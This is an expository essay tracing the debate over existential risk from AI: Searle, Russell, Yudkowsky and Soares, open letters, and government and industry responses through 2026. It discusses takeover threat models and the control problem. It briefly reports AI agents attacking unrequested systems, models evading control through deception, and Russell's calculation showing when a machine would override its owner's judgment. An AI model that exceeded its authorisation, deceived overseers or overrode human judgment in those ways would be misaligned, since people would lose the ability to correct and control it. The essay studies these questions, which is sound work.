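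The best-known attack came from John Searle, a philosopher of mind at the University of California, Berkeley, who had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. His review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, appeared in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. It misstated the book by describing Bostrom as warning of an "impending apocalypse" from machines that would arrive "soon". Bostrom in fact thought that the AI experts in a recent survey put too little weight on late arrival dates.

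Searle's main objection, which does not depend on when a superintelligence might be built, was that it could set out to destroy people only if it had a real motive. He argued that real motives require consciousness and that computers are not conscious. They have, he wrote, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue did not literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it did not know that it was playing. Searle accepted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he denied that the robots could decide to do so themselves.

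Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied before the issue's cover date. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), he thought Searle had the matter backwards, since a machine's danger lies in its behaviour. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replied at greater length in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), using Searle's own example against him. If you were trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue moved a robotic knight that could crush you, you would want to know which positions the program tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. You would care much less whether it "really" plays chess. MIRI also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 without any ill will.

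Bostrom had anticipated Searle's objection. He had called his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (conscious experience), and he wrote in a note that his argument does not assume true intentionality either. As MIRI points out, Searle did not mention these passages. Bostrom's argument needs a system that reliably selects actions that bring about some outcome, not the malice that Searle took the danger to require. Searle agreed that unconscious machines could fly aeroplanes and win at chess.

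One way to defend his position would be to show that planning across all human affairs requires consciousness. MIRI conceded that nobody could rule this out. But it would only mean that a superintelligence must be conscious or can never exist, and neither result implies that one would be safe if it did exist.

Also in 2014, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that AI pessimists had projected "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when being smart is not the same as wanting something. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, and Pinker found it reassuring because he thought a machine with no built-in urge to dominate would have no reason to try. MIRI replied that a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could still seek to dominate as a means of getting the computers it needs. So orthogonality alone can support either side, and the pessimistic conclusion depends on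 instrumental convergence.

### Russell's Human Compatible

Philosophers and futurists had made most of the case so far, and AI researchers could easily dismiss it as the work of outsiders. It was harder to dismiss Russell that way, because he had co-written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. His *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, criticized what he called the standard model of AI research, in which people specify an objective and the machine gets better at achieving it. Russell argued that if the objective leaves something out, making the machine more capable leads to worse outcomes.

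Russell had already explained why in a 2014 reply to sceptics, which MIRI quotes. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective mentions only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values whenever that helps even slightly with the objective. If people care about one of those other variables, they may lose it entirely. One of the book's examples is a geoengineering robot that removes acid from the oceans by using up the oxygen that people breathe. Russell compared the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The problem can arise without superintelligence, since any optimiser with a badly chosen target can do some damage, and the damage grows with the optimiser's power.

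His proposed remedy has three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. These principles are meant to guide the design of systems, not to be programmed in as rules. One technique that fits them is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour.

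A machine's uncertainty about its owner's preferences matters most when someone tries to switch it off. The machine might estimate that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If it acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. But if it proposes the action and lets the owner decide, and the owner knows which case holds, the owner will block the bad action and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let the owner control the off switch. It would gain nothing by asking if it were certain about the owner's preferences.

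The result depends on the owner being a reasonably good judge. If the owner makes the wrong call with probability *e* in either case, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which drops below 2 once *e* exceeds 0.4. In this example, a machine that estimates its owner is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time serves the owner's preferences better by ignoring the owner's judgment. People often judge complicated plans badly, and they also disagree with each other, so Russell's proposal leaves many problems unsolved. Still, it gave computer scientists a model they could write down and test, which Bostrom's catalogue of control methods mostly had not.

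In The Guardian, Ian Sample called Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* "the most important book on AI this year". David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in Nature that Russell had failed to convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, and that he struggled to find any intelligence in Russell's example of a robot that suffocates humanity to fix the oceans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued similarly in the New York Times that common sense, values and social judgment are part of general intelligence. Both were in effect rejecting Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom would answer that they use "intelligence" to mean more than skill at planning, and that skill at planning is enough to do harm. Leslie and Mitchell could reply that nobody has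 shown that this skill can become general without common sense, values and social judgment.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky had grown steadily more pessimistic by the time he wrote a book for a general audience. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, which announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because humanity was not going to solve alignment. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It entered the New York Times bestseller lists, and *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists it as eighth among non-fiction titles on Apple Books, and second in the UK.

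Yudkowsky and Soares follow the outline of Bostrom's argument but apply it to the technology that had appeared since 2014. Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, but engineers can tell little about the system from those numbers, much as biologists can tell little about a personality from DNA. Because systems that pursue goals do better on many tasks, training tends to produce them, but it does not let anyone choose which goals they end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. They conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly have strange goals, would take the resources that people need, and would win any conflict as surely as a chess engine beats a human.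 About 30 per cent of new rocket types explode on their first flight, and their designers can usually build another, but the engineers who built a superintelligence would not survive to learn from their failure.

Bostrom had called catastrophe a plausible default, and Russell had described a design fault that engineers could correct. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain with anything like present methods, and they want governments to stop development. UnHerd, in a largely favourable review, describes their plan as a worldwide ban on frontier research, enforced by measures as extreme as bombing a data centre in a country that breaks it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a draft treaty that would oblige each party to prevent the development of superintelligence on its territory. The treaty would also ban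 activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, since nobody knows how far off the threshold is. No country or company wants to stop alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls this a collective action problem and argues that a halt would have to include all the relevant companies and governments.

Near-certainty is hard to reach in an argument with several steps. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests dividing the book's central claim into four parts that must all be true, including that current techniques can reach superintelligence and that the first lethal failure is final. A reader who gives each part a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. To reach 95 per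 cent, the parts must average nearly 99 per cent. But 66 per cent would still be an extraordinary risk, so a reader can find the title overstated and still agree with much of the book.

Many favourable reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepted its argument with less certainty. *Book Review*, on the forum LessWrong, accepts the thesis with "probably" inserted before "dies". UnHerd's reviewer found the argument compelling but suspected that its authors were too confident. The reviewer also pointed out that even two self-described optimists, the researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. Pope rejects the comparison between AI training and evolution. He thinks that training is more like human learning, which would make strange goals less likely. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025)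 noted in The Guardian that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

The hostile reviews were harsher than anything Bostrom had received from the general press. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, and Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that its authors were earnest but had no scientific case. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* found the argument urgent but "not well developed", after several lines about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and his more notorious admirers, which have no bearing on whether the premises are true. Clara Collier's criticism in *More Was Possible* is more useful because she knows the earlier work. She found the book less coherent than its authors' previous writings, with examples that do not quite make sense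 and premises they never fully explain.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objected that nobody had yet observed sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that was both lethal and impossible to fix. His evidence stops in 2025, and misalignment of that kind would probably leave no one to report it. Another reviewer, who had been hostile, changed his mind somewhat on the substance but still disliked the prose. In a later note to *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, he cites an experiment in which models gave positive judgments about 74 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent when they learned that such judgments would bring "punishment". The reviewer thought this was a step towards having a goal, though not yet a goal.

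The most substantial disagreement from a philosopher came from William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. MacAskill takes the risk seriously, so his disappointment with the book is more telling than Marche's. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong post defending the book, he put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent. He favoured "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including some to slow an intelligence explosion. He found no reason in the book to be confident that all such work would be insufficient and that only a global halt would make a difference.

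He also feared that the message would do harm. He described talking to a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which the donor considered stupid. The book's defenders had two main answers. The first, which repeated the treacherous turn argument, was that nobody can test a superintelligence in the conditions that matter. The second was that small measures do not obviously add up to a machine that spares everyone, so honesty requires proposing the large one.

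Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and Yudkowsky and Soares is about the speed of takeoff. MacAskill's best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in a single year. He gave much larger jumps a 10 to 20 per cent chance. UnHerd's reviewer likewise traced part of the disagreement to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that a system could go from harmless to dangerous within hours. If MacAskill is right about the speed, people will have months or years to notice mistakes and get help from systems that are not yet superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be no such period. Bostrom's 2014 formula still describes this disagreement, and to resolve it they would need to know the recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make a system more intelligent.

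## Public figures, open letters and official responses

People who have heard that AI might end humanity are more likely to have seen a headline about a famous person who was worried than to have read Bostrom, Russell or Yudkowsky. Between 2014 and 2017, the best-known public figures voicing this worry were physicists and businessmen, few of whom had done AI research. From 2023 they were mostly scientists who had helped to build the technology, and by 2026 they included staff of the companies that sell it.

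Many of them also signed open letters and joint statements, with requests ranging from more research to an outright ban. In the latest, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of AI companies asked for tools that do not yet exist.

| Text | What the signatories wanted | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Letter on research priorities, January 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | Over 150 at first, later over 8,000 |
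| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Voluntary support for 23 principles | Over 5,000 |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Hundreds, including over 100 professors of AI |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 100,000 |
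| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development | 1,171 |

The numbers of signatures are not directly comparable. Members of the public could sign the pause letter, and in its first days pranksters added the names of people such as Xi Jinping. Only employees of leading AI companies signed the 2026 statement, so its 1,171 signatures are probably a better sign of informed worry than the 100,000 collected in 2025.

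### Physicists and businessmen, 2014 to 2017

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Prompted by the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind, they repeated Good's argument that machines could improve their own design. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes this passage. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was doing serious research on the problem, but they did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. They compared the lack of research to hearing that aliens were on their way and replying that the lights would be on.

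The article came out about two months before *Superintelligence*, so the book's success cannot explain it. The book did influence Musk's remarks that year. In August he recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and suggested some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. In December, when a BBC interviewer asked Hawking about new software for his speech synthesiser, he said that full AI could end the human race. Gates expressed concern in January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He expected machines to take over many jobs first and to become intelligent enough to worry about a few decades later, and he said he could not understand why some people were unconcerned.

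None of the three added to Bostrom's arguments, but they gave newspapers a reason to report them, since a warning from Hawking was more newsworthy than a philosopher's chapter on takeoff speeds.

Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce existential risks, with Hawking and Musk on its scientific advisory board. The institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico on the first weekend of 2015, circulated a letter there, and published it on 12 January. The signatories said that AI might help eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should pursue these benefits while avoiding pitfalls. They wanted AI systems to "do what we want them to do".

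A twelve-page research agenda accompanied the open letter and divided the work into four areas. Verification concerns whether engineers built the system correctly, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Security covers protection from attack, and control covers whether people can still fix a system that was built wrongly. Much of the agenda deals with self-driving cars, weapons, privacy and jobs. Near the end, it describes an intelligence explosion as a possibility that deserves research.

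The letter's signatories wanted more AI research and had not pledged to limit it, although the BBC's headline was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research". Tegmark had hoped to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought that one-sided coverage of the dangers was giving the field a bad name. People from both groups signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with deep learning, who would disagree openly about the risk of extinction eight years later. Because a person could sign the letter and still think the idea of a robot takeover silly, it is poor evidence that AI researchers believed in the risk in 2015, but it did make the subject safer to discuss. Days later Musk gave the institute $10 million for research.

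The institute's next letter, in July 2015, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. These weapons are a separate problem, since a drone can kill the wrong people without having superhuman intelligence, but some of the same well-known people signed both letters.

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers kept a proposed principle only if at least 90 per cent of the participants supported it. Of the 23 they kept, five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five the longer term. One of the longer-term principles is that systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety measures. Another is that people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Many leading researchers had now endorsed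 a text that mentioned existential risk. But the wording made it easy to agree, because even someone who thought the expected impact was close to zero could accept the principle without taking any precautions.

Governments did very little in response. In an October 2016 report on the future of AI, the White House acknowledged the worry about superintelligence but concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, in a resolution that placed no obligations on companies. The third of the four tests for a mainstream subject is that governments spend money, found an office or make a rule, and the first wave mostly failed it.

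### Scientists change their minds, 2023 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Unlike the 2015 letter, it contained a demand specific enough that anyone could tell whether companies had complied. The signatories, among them Bengio, Russell and Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, use the time to agree on safety rules, and accept a government moratorium if they would not stop voluntarily. They warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". No major laboratory paused, and Musk was already setting up his own AI company.

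Hinton did not sign. On 1 May The New York Times reported that he had left Google, where he had worked for a decade, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. His departure was news because he was one of the people most responsible for modern AI and had changed his mind about it. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and he no longer thought so. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly.

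Bengio's change was similar. He had known of the argument for years, partly from Russell's book, but had not made it central to his work. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades. He and Hinton were both reacting mainly to what new systems could do, and neither reported finding a flaw in his earlier objections to Bostrom.

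On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in the United States, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested using one sentence because each extra claim in a letter gives someone a reason not to sign. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Yann LeCun refused, and within weeks he told reporters that fears of an AI takeover were ridiculous.

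Philosophers were well represented among the signatories. Besides Chalmers, they included Peter Singer, best known for his work on animals and global poverty, Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind, and Peter Railton, a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan. Singer, Dennett and Railton had all built their careers on subjects other than existential risk. Rees and Kurzweil also signed. Twenty years earlier, Rees had compared the belief of Kurzweil and others in the singularity with belief in the Rapture.

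It is hard to tell why someone signed a one-sentence statement. In 2015 Dennett had written that the singularity looked like an urban legend, and that the real danger was people handing authority to machines too stupid to deserve it. He might have changed his mind by 2023, or he might have signed because incompetent machines in charge of weapons or power grids could also be catastrophic, which is not Bostrom's argument. The statement gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as consistently as someone who puts it at 90.

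The May 2023 statement was also meant to make the most severe risks of AI easier to discuss. In a note published with it, the organisers wrote that people still found it difficult to speak up about these risks. Researchers who privately worry but assume their colleagues would laugh will keep quiet, even when those colleagues share the worry. A public list of signatories removes that assumption without giving anyone new evidence about AI. After the statement, a philosopher or civil servant who raised the possibility of extinction could point to two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and did not have to defend the whole idea first.

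The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, is much more demanding. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed alongside Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, but they did not sign this one, which would have stopped what they were trying to build.

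### Company staff and the Coxon resignation

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies issued their own statement. They wrote that their employers could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Like the supporters of a treaty against superintelligence, they recognised that nobody wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules that would let everyone slow down together. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

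The statement asks for a way to slow AI development and leaves the decision about whether to use it for later. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) wrongly reported it as a call for the government to slow development now. The BBC had made much the same mistake in 2015. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. The one-sentence statement of 2023 had the same purpose.

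On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. US Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

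Other researchers had already left both companies over safety, but the reply from inside Anthropic was more unusual. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills every human within ten years at more than 10 per cent, while assuring readers that Anthropic was "trying its best".

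One resignation is weak evidence about the size of the risk, however many people read about it. For example, if two companies employed 10,000 people between them, and one in 2,000 would quit each year with a public warning even if the danger were negligible, the public should expect five such warnings a year. Hubinger's reply is harder to explain this way, because he did not have to respond to Coxon's post and his reply embarrassed his employer. The 1,171 names from July are harder still to explain. But these people read the same papers, work on the same systems and often know each other, so their opinions are far from independent.

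The industry's leaders responded that Saturday, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for slower development. An hour later, Musk wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details still had to be worked out.

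Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his position because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He did not give Coxon as a reason. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because, he explained, the models of that time could not scheme or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He believed researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two.

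His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

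Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the international agreements he had in mind, from easiest to hardest. Governments might first ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then agree to test models before release, and finally set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

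Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would follow. In October Anthropic announced that it had given such access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. These arrangements let outsiders see how a company behaves without slowing its work.

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, everyone would know they were seeking favourable regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the danger worse, but objected to letting the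 industry police itself when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Critics have argued since at least 2023 that warnings about AI's dangers serve the companies.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also argued that the chance of disaster depends on how companies train and test their systems and on how societies govern them, so he rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Coxon could accept all of that, since his complaint was about how the companies were behaving.

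### Bletchley, Paris and after

Officials took up the subject quickly in 2023. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the one-sentence statement and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully". In October President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the US government. The dangers listed in the order included a model evading human control through deception.

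Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The declaration did not use the word "extinction". Britain founded an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced a similar one. Bengio agreed to lead an international scientific report. The subject now had offices, staff and budgets, and so passed the third test nine years after Hawking's article.

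Safety stayed on the agenda at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The French hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 called it an "Action Summit" and gave most of the programme to investment, jobs and the public interest. J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States did not. Trump had already cancelled Biden's order, and within days of the summit Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security.

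Nobody had refuted the argument. Bengio's report, with its chapter on loss of control, came out less than two weeks before the Paris meeting. But different people now held office, and they were more afraid of falling behind China or missing the investment boom. Brookings welcomed the turn away from existential risk, arguing that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That was a reasonable argument for putting the problem off in July 2025, but it depended on a limitation that did not last. A year later, the AI companies' own staff were warning that automated research was close.

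Official attention returned in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls this a "dangerous tipping point". Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

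- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The same day, the AI Security Institute, which had dropped "safety" from its name less than two years earlier, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

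The first of Burnham's four parts is close to a definition of alignment, and the tipping point is Good's intelligence explosion under another name. But the announcement does not mention extinction, and it also discusses ordinary cyberattacks at length, including a recent one on the government department that pays pensions. The compact is still a proposal, and a later government could drop it as easily as earlier ones dropped the promises made at Bletchley.

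Pope Leo XIV had spoken a month earlier, on 30 October, to AI researchers at the Vatican. InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises his position as "machines are instruments, not persons". He warned against giving AI systems rights or legal personality and wanted humans to remain responsible for decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. According to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), he said the most urgent task was to identify international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice.

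The Pope worried that people might hand over their responsibility, whereas Bostrom worried that a machine might take control whether or not people handed it over, so the Pope's position should not be counted as an endorsement of Bostrom's argument. The two views are compatible, because an instrument can escape its user's control without being a person, as MIRI pointed out in its reply to Searle. They also lead to some of the same policies, which may be why politicians can speak about "human control" without deciding what they are afraid of.

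### Did endorsements cause the change?

The order of events in 2023 and 2026 does not settle whether public interventions caused the responses that followed. Sunak announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the one-sentence statement. But he had already met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May and discussed existential threats with them. All three then signed the statement, so the effects of the meeting and the signatures are hard to separate. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, but in September 2026 the summer's security incidents, the July statement and the approaching American elections were all adding to the same pressure.

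The period between the Bletchley and Paris summits is a better test of whether endorsements keep governments interested. Interest fell sharply, even though the famous signatories did not withdraw their names and Hinton became more famous by winning a Nobel Prize in October 2024. It returned when AI systems had become much more capable. Endorsements seem to help mainly politicians who already have some reason to act.

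*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017), used paid annotators to rate passages about AI published in The New York Times from 1986 to 2016. Discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009, five years before Hawking and Musk spoke up, and had been more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worries about losing control of AI had also grown towards the end of the period. Hawking and Musk therefore did not start the general interest in AI, though they may have raised the share of it that concerned control. This is uncertain, because articles reporting Hawking's warning count towards the trend whether or not readers believed him.

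Research output fits the endorsement theory less well. Jehn and colleagues counted papers and found that the number on AI risk grew at about the same rate as the number on other global catastrophes, though Musk and Hawking had not campaigned comparably about those. Job advertisements for philosophers of AI rose in 2020, when GPT-3 was released and there was no major open letter.

Experiments on climate change suggest how expert opinion affects public beliefs. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2015) told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Those participants raised their estimate of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points, while their own beliefs and worries changed much less. The effect for AI is probably weaker, because AI experts have no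 comparable consensus to report. In 2023, for example, people who read about Hinton's warnings could also read LeCun saying the opposite. A list of several hundred signatures shows that many experts are worried, but not what proportion of experts they are, because it doesn't count those who declined to sign.

Endorsements probably had more influence on who felt free to write about the subject. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) is a small example. Salvador Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, wrote it for the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, whose readers had no particular reason to care about Bostrom. He conceded that superintelligence "might seem fanciful" but immediately added that recognised scholars and leading figures in the AI industry had endorsed the possibility, and that Oxford and Cambridge had institutes studying it. He then made an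 argument that few of those figures would have welcomed. Even if engineers solved alignment, he wrote, competition would favour the firms that used superintelligent machines to grow fastest, which could ruin the environment and leave most people, including the firms' owners, with nothing.

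## Longtermist ethics, donors and research institutes

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes that Pueyo cited in 2018 existed because a few philosophers considered extinction an unusually large moral problem and a few rich people agreed to fund research on it. The moral idea preceded the funding by about twenty years. The case for worrying about AI depends less on this idea than the idea's supporters and critics often assume.

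### Parfit's comparison

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. With today's population of about 8 billion, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion people, and extinction would kill another 80 million. Parfit nevertheless thought the second difference was much greater, because 80 million survivors could eventually rebuild civilisation, and their descendants might live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* quotes his view that destroying mankind would be "much worse than most people think".

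The comparison assumes that something is lost when people who could have lived never do. Some philosophers reject this because they hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. On this view the last 80 million deaths are dreadful, but the absence of future generations is not a further loss. Parfit's own work made the view hard to hold without exceptions, because large decisions affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. If people today ruin the soil, those who go hungry in 200 years would never have existed under a different policy, so the policy has not made them worse off. Most people still think ruining the soil is wrong. But a philosopher can agree with them and still deny that anyone has a reason to make the future as populous as possible.

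*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by Bostrom, extended Parfit's thought from Earth to the reachable universe. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though he cited a rough estimate that each century of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up less than 1 per cent of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than ten million years. By this reasoning, a pause of a few years in AI development loses almost nothing, so it is worthwhile if it makes disaster even slightly less likely. The conclusion changes for anyone who cares only about people now alive, since many of them would die waiting for medicine that faster progress might have brought.

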